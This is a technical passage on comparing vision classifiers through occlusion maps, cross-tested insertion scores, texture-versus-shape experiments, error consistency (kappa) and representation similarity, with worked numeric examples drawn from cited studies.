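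Jiang and colleagues made the maps for their main experiment with iGOS++, a method that adjusts a mask over the image until it covers a small, smooth region with a large effect on the class score. The maps had 28 × 28 cells, the finest grid on which iGOS++ worked well for all the networks. They tested 19 networks on one another's maps, using the same 5,000 ImageNet images as in their patch searches. These are the normalised insertion scores for six of the networks, with a blurred fill:

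| Scored model | VGG19's regions | ResNet50's | ConvNeXt-T's | Swin-T's | DeiT-S's | Distilled DeiT-S's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.944 | 0.863 | 0.651 | 0.715 | 0.699 | 0.789 |
| ResNet50 | 0.880 | 0.926 | 0.719 | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.844 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.823 | 0.821 | 0.947 | 0.796 | 0.783 | 0.824 |
| Swin-T | 0.824 | 0.818 | 0.749 | 0.943 | 0.788 | 0.835 |
| DeiT-S | 0.853 | 0.854 | 0.789 | 0.848 | 1.008 | 0.946 |
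| Distilled DeiT-S | 0.852 | 0.873 | 0.798 | 0.850 | 0.890 | 0.995 |

Jiang and colleagues compared the networks using kernel PCA, which plots them in two dimensions so that similar ones tend to lie close together. They saw five groups: older convolutional networks (VGG19 and ResNet50), ResNet50s trained with newer methods, ConvNeXt and its variants, ordinary transformers, and transformers distilled from a convolutional network. Distillation moved transformers closer to the convolutional networks.

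The scores separate some groups more clearly than others. The three distilled transformers score between 0.90 and 0.93 on one another's regions, and the three newer ResNet50s between 0.84 and 0.87. But ConvNeXt-T scores higher on VGG19's regions (0.82) than on those of its own three modified versions (0.80). Swin-T also scores higher on VGG19's regions (0.82) than on those of DeiT-S (0.79) or Nest-T (0.75), which are also transformers. Its grouping with the transformers must come largely from the scores in the other direction, since DeiT-S scores 0.85 on Swin-T's regions and VGG19 only 0.72.

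Testing retrained copies of one design on each other's regions gives a ceiling for the scores between different designs. Jiang and colleagues trained three copies each of several designs and cross-tested them. The mean insertion score was 0.87 for Swin-T, 0.89 for a newer ResNet50, 0.93 for DeiT-S and LeViT-256, and 0.96 for the distilled DeiT-S. If these means include each copy's score on its own map, the real ceilings are lower. For Swin-T, removing the three own-map scores of about 0.94 from the nine would leave an average of about 0.83, just above its 0.82 on VGG19's regions. By this measure, Swin-T can use the regions of VGG19, a much older convolutional network, almost as well as those of another Swin-T.

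The networks also differ on single images. When only some of the regions important to Swin-T are visible in a photograph of a cougar, Swin-T gives the correct class a probability of 77%, DeiT-S 85% and the distilled DeiT-S 97%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that networks from different groups would combine well. Averaging ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and a newer ResNet50 gave 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet, against 82.1% for ConvNeXt-T, the best of the three. An ensemble from a single group would probably also improve accuracy, so without that comparison the result is little evidence that mixing groups helps.

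### The asymmetry between old and new networks

The scores depend on the direction of the test. ConvNeXt-T does much better on VGG19's regions than VGG19 does on ConvNeXt-T's, with all three kinds of map that Jiang and colleagues tried:

| Maps | VGG19 on its own | VGG19 on ConvNeXt-T's | ConvNeXt-T on its own | ConvNeXt-T on VGG19's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGOS++, blurred fill | 0.944 | 0.651 | 0.947 | 0.823 |
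| iGOS++, zeros | 0.617 | 0.317 | 0.683 | 0.709 |
| Score-CAM | 0.742 | 0.517 | 0.632 | 0.752 |

Jiang and colleagues think older networks use fewer features, which are probably a subset of those that newer networks use. In the previous section's dog example, the head ranks first in A's map, so B, which can use either the head or the tail, scores high on it. The tail may rank first in B's map, in which case A scores low until the head is shown.

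The subset explanation may be right, but the asymmetry could also come from poor maps. Score-CAM takes the feature maps inside a network and weights each by the class score it produces when used as a mask on the image. All eight networks tested, including ConvNeXt-T itself, score lowest on ConvNeXt-T's Score-CAM maps, and all eight get their best or joint-best score on VGG19's. ConvNeXt-T's map therefore can't be a good ranking of the regions it relies on, so VGG19's score of 0.517 on that map doesn't show that VGG19 doesn't use the evidence ConvNeXt-T uses.

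Score-CAM also did badly on a related network, ConvNeXt Small, in *Learn to Rank* (2026). Its deletion score was 0.38 with a mean-colour fill, while the paper's own method scored 0.12 with black and 0.18 with blur. Jiang and colleagues consider iGOS++ much better than Score-CAM, because most networks score above 0.9 on their own iGOS++ maps when the fill is blurred. With a zero fill, however, ConvNeXt-T scores lower on its own iGOS++ map than on VGG19's. Blurred iGOS++ is the only one of the three options in which both networks score higher on their own map than on the other's. It also has the smallest asymmetry, 0.17, compared with 0.39 for iGOS++ with zeros and 0.24 for Score-CAM.

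Another possible cause is tolerance of missing pixels. A network that copes well with partial images will score well on anyone's regions. With zeros as the fill, VGG19 has the lowest score of the six networks on every other network's regions, and every other network gets its lowest score on ConvNeXt-T's. This suggests a simple model in which each score depends on the two networks separately:

expected score = overall average + effect of the scored network + effect of the network that supplied the map

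When fitted to the 30 scores between different networks, this model accounts for 0.37 of the 0.39 gap with zeros and 0.14 of the 0.17 gap with blur. So the asymmetry comes mostly from VGG19's generally low scores and the generally poor performance of ConvNeXt-T's maps on other networks, and very little is specific to the pair. An old network with a narrow set of features would produce this pattern, but so would a network that tolerates masking poorly and a poor set of maps.

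The same calculation shows which pairs of networks are especially similar. With blur, VGG19 and ResNet50 score 0.08 and 0.06 higher than expected on each other's regions, and DeiT-S and its distilled version each score about 0.04 higher. Swin-T and DeiT-S score only 0.01 higher, so there is little sign of a special similarity between those two transformers.

With blur, ConvNeXt-T has a deletion score of 0.24 on VGG19's regions, and VGG19 has 0.19 on ConvNeXt-T's. ConvNeXt-T therefore keeps more of its score than VGG19 does, whether the other network's top regions are shown first or removed first. A network that can also use evidence elsewhere in the image would do this, as the subset explanation implies, but so would a network that tolerates missing pixels. Distinguishing these explanations would require ConvNeXt-T's scores on randomly chosen regions, which the tables do not include.

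### Sufficient pixels that fail on a retrained copy

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) ran a harsher transfer test on CIFAR-10. They hid the pixels of each image one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least, until only 5% remained, about 51 of 1,024. The remaining pixels were often scattered in patterns that meant nothing to people, who could identify only 19% of such images.

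A ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of images that kept only the 5% of pixels selected for it, almost the same as its accuracy on full images. On these reduced images, accuracy was 29.2% for ResNet20, 27.5% for VGG16, and only 25.8% for a second ResNet18 trained in the same way from different starting weights. When the 5% of pixels were chosen at random, the networks scored about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

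The second ResNet18, a retrained copy of the first, did no better than VGG16, so the test cannot detect any effect of the difference in design between ResNet18 and VGG16. Carter and colleagues conclude that many different patterns in the data are enough to classify the images, and that each network learns its own. Part of the failure may also come from the search, which can pick any combination of single pixels and may find one that happens to suit a particular set of weights. Retrained copies could use one another's regions well in the iGOS++ maps, which are much coarser, with each cell covering 8 × 8 pixels of a 224-pixel image.

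Carter and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained new networks on the 5% images instead of testing existing ones. A ResNet20 and a VGG16 trained on ResNet18's selected pixels each correctly classified 94.9% of test images reduced the same way. They take this as evidence that the pixels carry real information about the classes, whatever the architecture. But a ResNet20 trained and tested on full images reaches only 92.5%, and 5% of the pixels are unlikely to contain more evidence about the object than the whole image does. The selection itself probably reveals ResNet18's prediction, because the algorithm chose the pixels to support that label. This is more plausible given Rong and colleagues' finding that a network can often predict the class from the pattern of hidden positions alone. A cross-test should therefore use model B without retraining it on A's regions.

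More recent networks can do much better on each other's pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) optimised masks for ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-Tiny, and measured how much of the target-class probability each network kept with a budget of 10% of the pixels. ConvNeXt-Tiny kept 67.7% on its own masks and 53.6% on the transformer's. ViT-S/16 kept 60.3% on ConvNeXt-Tiny's masks, slightly more than the 58.8% it kept on its own.

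This is weaker evidence than it first appears that the transformer can use what ConvNeXt-Tiny relies on, because a random map kept 51.6%, only 8.7 percentage points less. Integrated Gradients kept 40.8%, less than the random map, so a cross-test based on its maps would have made the two networks look almost unrelated. In the ImageNet experiments by Carter and colleagues, a random 10% of the pixels left ResNet50 with an accuracy of 0.3% and Inception v3 with 0.75%. Accuracy and retained probability are different measures, but the result for random pixels clearly varies greatly between experiments.

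### Controls for a cross-test

Four controls deal with most of these problems:

- **Each model's score on its own regions.** If B does better on A's regions than on its own, B's map is a poor ranking of what B relies on, and A's score on that map means little. This also catches occlusion maps that are nearly blank because the evidence is redundant.
- **Random regions of equal area.** They should have the same shape as the real ones, because scattered pixels give a coarse view of the whole picture while a single block does not. A's map of a different image is a good choice, since it keeps the usual clumps and the bright middle.
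- **A second map method.** An occlusion map and an optimised mask have different weaknesses. If B scores low on A's regions with both, a faulty map is a less likely explanation.
- **A retrained copy of each model.** The copy's score on the original's regions is the ceiling. Where retraining is impossible, the own-region score has to serve, but it is usually too high because the method fitted the map to that exact network.

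The first two controls combine into one figure that allows for tolerance:

adjusted score = (B on A's regions − B on random regions) / (B on its own regions − B on random regions)

Suppose B scores 0.70 on A's regions, 0.55 on random ones and 0.80 on its own. Its adjusted score is (0.70 − 0.55) / (0.80 − 0.55) = 0.60. If A scores 0.50 on B's regions, 0.20 on random ones and 0.80 on its own, its adjusted score is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. The raw scores differ by 0.20 and the adjusted scores by 0.10, so half of the raw gap was due to B's greater tolerance. The adjusted score is unstable when the denominator is small. For ViT-S/16 the score would be 8.7 / 7.2 = 1.2, and a small error in any of the three measurements could change it a lot.

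Reporting B's score with 5%, 10% and 20% of the image visible is also useful, because the insertion score averages over the whole sequence, including the later steps, when most of the image is visible and the order hardly matters. Two rankings of very different quality can therefore have similar insertion scores.

Once the maps exist, a cross-test takes little computation. With 500 images and 20 steps, scoring both models on their own regions, each other's regions and a random set takes 500 × 20 × 2 × 3 = 60,000 passes, or about a minute at 1,000 images a second. Repeating the test with a second fill doubles the computation, but is advisable because the choice between blur and zeros changed the gap between VGG19 and ConvNeXt-T so much.

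Even with good controls, a high score shows only that A's regions are enough for B's prediction when they are revealed in that order and the rest of the image is covered with that fill. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised maps for the insertion score and found that the score could stay high after the internal features behind it had changed. It tested one network at a time, and two different networks are even less likely to process the same pixels in the same way.

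### Distances built from explanations

Cross-testing gives two scores for each pair of models, one in each direction. Some researchers want a single distance instead, often to find out whether one company has copied another's model. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Zest of LIME*, proposed a distance called Zest, which compares two models' LIME explanations over a set of reference images. For each image, it works like this:

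1. Divide the image into segments and hide random groups of them.
2. Run both models on the resulting images.
3. For each model, fit a linear model that predicts the output from which segments are hidden.

The fitted weights show how much each segment influences the output. Zest joins the weights from all the reference images into one long list per model and computes the cosine distance between the two lists:

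distance = 1 − (sum of u × v) / √( sum of u² × sum of v² )

Suppose an image has three segments, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 for model A and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 for model B. The products sum to 0.25, the squares sum to 0.41 for A and 0.19 for B, and the cosine distance is 1 − 0.25 / √(0.41 × 0.19) ≈ 0.10. Doubling all of one model's weights would not change the distance.

Zest needs only the models' outputs, so it works across architectures. Jia and colleagues used it to detect stolen models and to check machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training data from a model. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) used it to help identify malicious servers that had planted a hidden behaviour in the model they were paid to train. *ModelGiF* (2023) replaced the LIME weights with gradients across the input space and reported better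 results than competing methods on tasks including detecting copies and checking unlearning.

Like a similarity score between two maps, a Zest distance depends on the fill and needs a ceiling and a floor to serve as evidence about shared regions. The images with the largest weights can also dominate the distance, because Zest joins the lists of weights from all the images.

Success at detecting copies doesn't show that such a distance measures shared evidence well, because copies are easy to detect in simpler ways. In *Queries, Representation & Detection*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) tested a method that uses no explanations. They took images that the original model misclassifies and checked whether the suspect model gives the same wrong label. On two existing benchmarks, this did about as well as the best of the more complex methods, and on one of the data sets it did better.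 They concluded that the field needs harder benchmarks. For two models that nobody suspects of copying, the rate of shared mistakes is still useful alongside the cross-test, because it can be measured without hiding pixels and so without choosing a fill.

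## Why matching maps do not show matching reasons

Two models with closely matching occlusion maps may still respond to different features within the same regions. This is true even if each model classifies well from the regions highlighted in the other's map. A real difference between two maps is stronger evidence than a match, because it proves that the models behave differently on at least some images.

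### What a difference proves

An occlusion map depends only on a model's scores for the original image and its occluded copies. If two models give the same score to every image, their maps are identical, provided the researcher uses the same windows, fill and target class for both. So if the maps of A and B differ at some position, the models score the original image, the occluded copy, or both differently.

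This conclusion holds for any pair of architectures, provided the researcher rules out differences that do not come from the models, such as different random fill values or small rounding differences between runs on a graphics processor. It applies only to the kind of score mapped, since two models with identical probabilities can have different logit maps.

The difference in behaviour may be limited to occluded images. Suppose both models give a photograph of a boat log-odds of 4.0 for "boat". With a grey square over part of the sky, A gives 3.9 and B gives 1.5. The models may still agree on every ordinary photograph. The difference could matter to the operator of a harbour camera with dirt on its lens, but hardly to someone sorting holiday pictures.

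The cause of the difference is also unknown. B may use the sky as evidence for boats, or it may handle grey squares badly. The difference may not come from the networks' designs either, because retrained copies of one design also have different maps.

### Two classifiers that read one patch

Two classifiers can have identical occlusion maps for a photograph and still give different answers when the object's colour, outline or background changes. None of the occluded copies used to make the maps shows the object with a different colour, outline or background, so matching maps do not show that the classifiers have the same reasons for their answers.

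Suppose a collection of photographs contains two kinds of road sign, red octagonal stop signs and blue round signs, always in the same patch of the image. The colour model gives "stop sign" log-odds of +3 if the patch is mostly red and −3 otherwise. The shape model gives +3 if the patch contains an octagon and −3 otherwise. The occlusion windows do not overlap, and one covers the patch exactly.

| Image | Colour model | Shape model |
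|---|---|---|
| Red octagon | +3 | +3 |
| Red octagon, patch hidden by grey | −3 | −3 |
| Red octagon, any other window hidden | +3 | +3 |
| Blue circle | −3 | −3 |
| Blue octagon | −3 | +3 |
| Red circle | +3 | −3 |

Both maps of a stop sign have a value of 6 at the patch and 0 everywhere else, so their Pearson correlation and SSIM are exactly 1. Both models also classify the whole collection correctly. But for a stop sign painted blue, the colour model gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.05 and the shape model 0.95.

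More photographs from the same collection would not reveal the difference, because colour and shape always go together there. Cross-testing would not reveal it either, since each model classifies perfectly from the patch that matters to the other. Smaller windows might help, because a grey square over one corner of the sign could break the octagon's outline while leaving most of the patch red. But this works only for features in different places. Colour and surface texture occupy the same pixels, so an opaque window that hides one also hides the other.

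A blurred fill could distinguish the two models, as with the lemon earlier, because it keeps the red and removes the corners. Researchers use such selective edits to study texture and shape.

### Texture against shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested networks on images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They then counted how often a network chose the shape's class, out of the images for which it chose either the shape's or the texture's class.

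ResNet-50's answers matched the shape 22% of the time, VGG-16's 17%, GoogLeNet's 31% and AlexNet's 43%. People's answers matched it 96% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues then trained another ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicted the class. This network's answers matched the shape 81% of the time.

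In the image of the cat with elephant skin, the texture and the shape belong to the same animal, so the occlusion maps of the two ResNet-50s could both peak there even if one network labelled it "elephant" and the other "cat". This likely follows from the result, but Geirhos and colleagues did not compare occlusion maps. The two networks also differ in accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, with 76% for the one trained on ordinary photographs and 60% for the one trained only on stylised images.

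Researchers still disagree about which feature convolutional networks depend on most. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that a cue-conflict image shows which feature a network follows when two features point to different classes, but not how much it depends on each in an ordinary photograph. The paper also points out that style transfer gives texture an advantage by spreading it over the background, and that the "texture" often contains colours and pieces of outline.

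They removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories. They disturbed shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. The table gives each network's accuracy on the original images and the share of it that remained after each edit.

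| | Original accuracy | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 95.4% | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, newer training | 93.1% | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 85.6% | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| DeiT | 93.2% | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP ViT | 93.6% | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

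Shuffling small pieces reduced every network's performance the most, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that the networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of parts.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that a larger fall in accuracy may only mean that the edit destroyed more information. They therefore measure the damage independently of the networks, by describing each image with a fixed set of handcrafted features and computing how far apart the categories lie relative to the spread within each category. If this ratio falls from 2.0 for the original images to 1.5 for blurred ones, the damage is 1 − 1.5/2.0 = 0.25. At similar levels of damage, all five of their convolutional networks lost more accuracy when images were blurred than when they were warped. The researchers take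 this as evidence that the networks rely on texture.

The reversal may be partly due to the choice of edits as well as to the matching. Jiang, Luo and colleagues replaced the shuffled pieces with warping and the edge-preserving filter with ordinary blur. At one fixed setting of each edit, before any matching, four of the five convolutional networks already lost more to blur than to warping. Blur also weakens outlines. In their measurements, it reduced the images' gradient similarity, which reflects shape, to 0.57 of the original value.

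Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, used separate images for shape and for texture, taken from classes that people recognise easily by one or the other. A standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on these images, close to neutral, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. They also criticise measuring preference as a ratio, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape preference, 0.8, as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

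Comparing two networks on the same edited images is more reliable than comparing two features within one network, because the edits may damage one feature more than the other, while both networks receive the same damaged images. In the table above, the two ResNet50s have the same architecture and similar accuracy on the original images, yet one keeps 28% of its accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle and the other keeps 62%. The newer training may have taught the second network to use more kinds of evidence, or only to tolerate cut-up images. Burgert and colleagues note that some training methods alter images in ways that resemble their edits.

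### Overlap that proves little

Two models can also assign different labels based on nearly the same pixels. In one photograph from the study by Kelly and colleagues, the minimal sufficient regions of EVA and ConvNeXt-Huge are similar in size and position. EVA correctly labels the picture "home theater", but ConvNeXt-Huge labels it "television". A reader who saw only the two regions would expect both models to give the same label.

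This example is a single picture, and its regions are not occlusion maps. Each region is sufficient for a different label, so the example does not compare the evidence for one class. The labels also overlap, since a home theatre normally contains a television. The two networks may detect the same screen and furniture but place the boundary between the classes differently. Even so, the shared region does not show that the networks treat its content in the same way.

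A match is even less informative in photographs with one large object in the middle. Almost any two competent classifiers depend on the object, so their maps overlap whatever features they use. Suppose the object fills 25% of the image, and each model's top 10% of cells lie inside it but are otherwise unrelated. Each of model A's top cells then has a 0.10/0.25 = 0.40 chance of being among model B's, so the expected overlap is 0.40, four times the 0.10 expected if the cells could be anywhere in the image. If the object fills only 10% of the image, the expected overlap is 1, because both models' top cells cover the whole object.

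The low overlaps that Kelly and colleagues found between models are consistent with this, because their method keeps only the few pixels that are just enough to produce a label. A wide occlusion window combines the effects of many pixels, which blurs such differences.

With outlines of the objects, a researcher can measure how much of the agreement comes from the object alone. For each image, the researcher places A's top cells at random inside the outline, in clumps of the usual size, and computes their overlap with B's top cells. If the real overlap is no higher than this random overlap, the maps show only that both models depend on the object. The models have more ways to differ on photographs with several objects or an informative background.

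### What the impossibility theorems cover

Some attribution methods have a more general weakness. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large group of methods, using a model's attributions for one input to infer how the model responds to changes in a feature near that input can be no better than random guessing. For example, the attributions may not help someone tell whether the output rises or stays the same when the feature increases.

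The theorems apply to methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for a set of reference inputs.
- **Linearity.** If the model only adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution is the same as if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorems also require a model class rich enough that a model's behaviour can change in one place without changing elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this requirement.

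The proof implies that, for a complete and linear method, infinitely many pairs of models have the same attributions for an input but respond to changes near it in completely different ways. Infinitely many other pairs have different attributions but behave the same way near the input. The second case is possible because attributions also depend on how the models behave at the reference inputs, which may be very unlike the input in question (a black image is a common choice).

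Occlusion is not complete, so these theorems do not cover it. In the earlier dog example, the map values add up to almost zero for the model that can use either part, and to twice the total fall for the model that needs both. Occlusion does satisfy the linearity condition if each non-overlapping window counts as one feature, because in a purely additive model the effect of hiding a window depends only on that window's own function.

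Although the theorems do not cover occlusion, it is still not a reliable guide to how a model responds to other changes. The colour model and the shape model have identical occlusion maps but respond differently to blue paint. A developer can also train a model so that maps of this kind conceal a feature the model uses.

### What occlusion does measure

These objections apply to inferring the reasons behind a score from the map. They do not affect the measurements, which are real changes in the model's output. If hiding the lesion lowers the score for "melanoma" by 3, anyone with access to the model can check this with two runs.

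Bilodeau and colleagues similarly advise users to state exactly what they want to know about a model and then run it repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer that question. Occlusion does this for questions such as "does covering this part of the picture with grey change the score?" A company that wants to know whether a sticker over one corner of a label would affect two scanners equally should cover that corner and compare the scores.

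An occlusion map shows how a classifier's score changes when part of the image is covered. Finding out what would happen if a label in the image were another colour requires a different test, which is to recolour the label and run the classifier again.

### Editing the shared region

To find out whether two models use the same feature in a region, the researcher changes one feature at a time and leaves the rest of the image alone:

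1. Select images on which both maps have their highest values in the same region, with both fills.
2. Draw an outline around the object or part in that region.
3. Make several edited copies of each image. Change the colour in one copy and keep the brightness. In another, replace the surface texture and keep the outline. In a third, cut the region into pieces and shuffle them.
4. Make a neutral copy for each kind of edit, with the same traces of editing but the original feature. For the shuffle, cut the region into pieces and put them back in their places. For the texture, paste in a different sample of the same material.
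5. Run both models on all the copies and record the log-odds of the same target class.
6. For each edit, subtract the score for the edited copy from the score for the neutral copy, and compare the two models image by image.

Suppose the average falls are as follows:

| Change to the region | Fall in A's log-odds | Fall in B's log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden by grey | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Recoloured | 2.8 | 0.3 |
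| New texture | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Pieces shuffled | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The two models depend equally on the region, but A depends much more on its colour and B on its texture. Reporting the falls separately avoids the problem with ratios that Kim and colleagues describe.

The edits should fit the images. In experiments by Burgert and colleagues, ResNet50s trained on everyday photographs lost the most accuracy when pieces of the image changed places. Most of those trained on medical images lost a lot of accuracy when the colour was removed, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than the others. A comparison of two tissue classifiers without a colour edit could therefore miss an important difference.

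An edit to an image rarely changes only one feature. Replacing the texture often changes the colours too, and shuffling pieces of the image creates edges between them. The size of the change is also hard to judge from pixels. In a test by Jiang, Luo and colleagues, shifting the whole image by five pixels greatly lowered two measures of preserved shape, although the object remained just as recognisable. Even if both models react equally to every edit, they may still differ in how they use a feature that none of the edits changed.

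In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network gets credit for a pair of pictures only if it classifies both correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81.

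One study tested 86 networks, including two ViT-B/16 vision transformers, one trained on labelled images and the other, SigLIP, on images with text. Their ImageNet accuracies were almost the same, 76.4% and 75.0%, but the label-trained network recognised both pictures in 23.6% of the pairs and SigLIP in 77.8%. BagNets, which can only use small patches, recognised both in at most 5.5%, so the edges where pieces meet do not seem to reveal what the pictures show.

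This test can check more than whether two models use the same features, because both pictures contain the same pieces in different arrangements. It helps to show whether the models combine parts in the same way, which was the strongest of the three claims at the start. However, the pictures look like paintings on a grey background, so a model may also fail because the style is unfamiliar.

### Moving the region to another background

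Two models may use an object in the same way and still differ in how much they need its surroundings. Occlusion can miss this when the background is redundant, as with the water around a boat. The researcher can replace the whole background at once:

1. Cut out the object along its outline and fill the gap in the original photograph.
2. Paste the object back into its own filled background, as a neutral copy.
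3. Paste it into backgrounds from other photographs of the same class, and into backgrounds from other classes. Keep its size and position.
4. Run both models on all the versions and compare the log-odds of the object's class.
5. Run both models on the backgrounds without the object.

Suppose A gives "boat" log-odds of 4.0 on the neutral copy, 3.9 on other water and 3.6 on a meadow, while B gives 4.0, 3.8 and 0.5. B's score depends on water much more than A's does, even if both occlusion maps peaked on the hull. If B also gave "boat" a high score on empty water, that would show that water alone is enough to produce a high score.

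Differences of this kind seem related to how much a network uses shape. Across the networks that Doshi and colleagues tested, the score on the rearranged pieces correlated at 0.76 with a measure of how far a network relies on the object rather than the background. The older measure of shape against texture correlated with that measure at only 0.32. These are trends across many networks, so a particular pair still has to be tested.

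The background test does not show which feature of the object a model uses. It can also exaggerate the importance of context. A boat pasted into a meadow has visible seams and the wrong light and shadows, any of which may lower a model's confidence. Pasting the boat onto different water helps as a comparison, because those images have similar seams but suitable surroundings.

### Comparing errors image by image

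Two models that use the same evidence should tend to fail on the same images. Equal accuracy does not show this, since each model could make its errors on a different fifth of the images. The method that *Beyond accuracy* (2020) calls error consistency compares how often both models are right or both are wrong with how often this would happen by chance. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which has the same formula as the Fleiss' kappa described earlier. Here the agreement expected by chance comes from the two models' accuracies:

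expected agreement = (accuracy of A × accuracy of B) + (error rate of A × error rate of B)

Suppose both models classify 80% of 1,000 images correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 640 images and both wrong on 40, so the expected agreement is 0.68. In fact, both are right on 720 and both wrong on 120, and each model is right alone on 80. The observed agreement is 0.84, which gives

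kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

The models fail together on three times as many images as expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and a negative kappa means the models tend to fail on different images.

The procedure takes one pass per image and model:

1. Run both models on a large set of labelled images without hiding anything.
2. Record for each image whether each model's top label is correct.
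3. Compute the observed agreement, the expected agreement and kappa.
4. Repeat with retrained copies of each model, to see how high kappa is for models of the same design.
5. Repeat on the edited images from the tests above.

This test covers the models' ordinary use, including images that an occlusion comparison often excludes because one model gets them wrong. *Beyond accuracy* interprets a kappa above 0 as a sign of similar strategies, but two quite different models will both fail on photographs that are blurred, mislabelled or too dark, which also raises kappa. The retrained copies provide a reference for judging how high the value is. Another reference is *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, which reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for pairs of a person and a model.

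Kappa also has a lower maximum when the accuracies differ. If A is right on 90% of the images and B on 70%, A must be right and B wrong on at least 20%. The highest possible agreement is therefore 0.80, and the agreement expected by chance is 0.66, so kappa cannot exceed 0.14/0.34 = 0.41. A kappa of 0.35 would then be close to the maximum.

Small samples give imprecise values. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.07 in the example with 1,000 images, and would be about ±0.22 with 100. For very accurate models, precision depends more on the number of errors than on the number of images. The colour model and the shape model make no errors on their collection, so the expected agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined. The two models would classify blue octagons and red circles differently, so the last step uses the edited images.

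Kappa counts two models as agreeing when both are wrong, even if one labels a dog "cat" and the other labels it "truck". It also helps to report the share of joint errors in which both models gave the same wrong label.

### Comparing internal representations

With access to the inside of both models, the researcher can check whether they also treat the same images as similar. The two networks' activations are not directly comparable, because they may differ in number and order. The comparison therefore uses relations between images:

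1. Run the same images through both models and store the activations of one layer for each image.
2. Within each model, compute the cosine similarity between the activations for every pair of images.
3. Correlate A's list of similarities with B's.

Well-chosen pairs make the result easier to interpret. Doshi and colleagues compared pairs of images that shared the same pieces but showed different animals with pairs that showed the same animal but used different pieces. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a large transformer, shared pieces made two images more similar. In its last layers, shared pieces no longer mattered, and images of the same animal were the most similar. In a ResNet50, shared pieces had the stronger effect through the final layer. This difference may help explain why, on the rearranged pictures, EVA-CLIP recognised both pictures in 78% of the pairs and the ResNet50 in 17%.

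Similar activations do not prove that two models compute their scores in the same way. A layer can contain information about shape that later layers do not use, and two models can weight the same information differently. Re Depaolini and Hasson note that agreement in internal representations does not guarantee agreement between attribution maps. To show that a model uses what a layer contains, a researcher has to change the activations and measure the effect on the score, as occlusion does with pixels.
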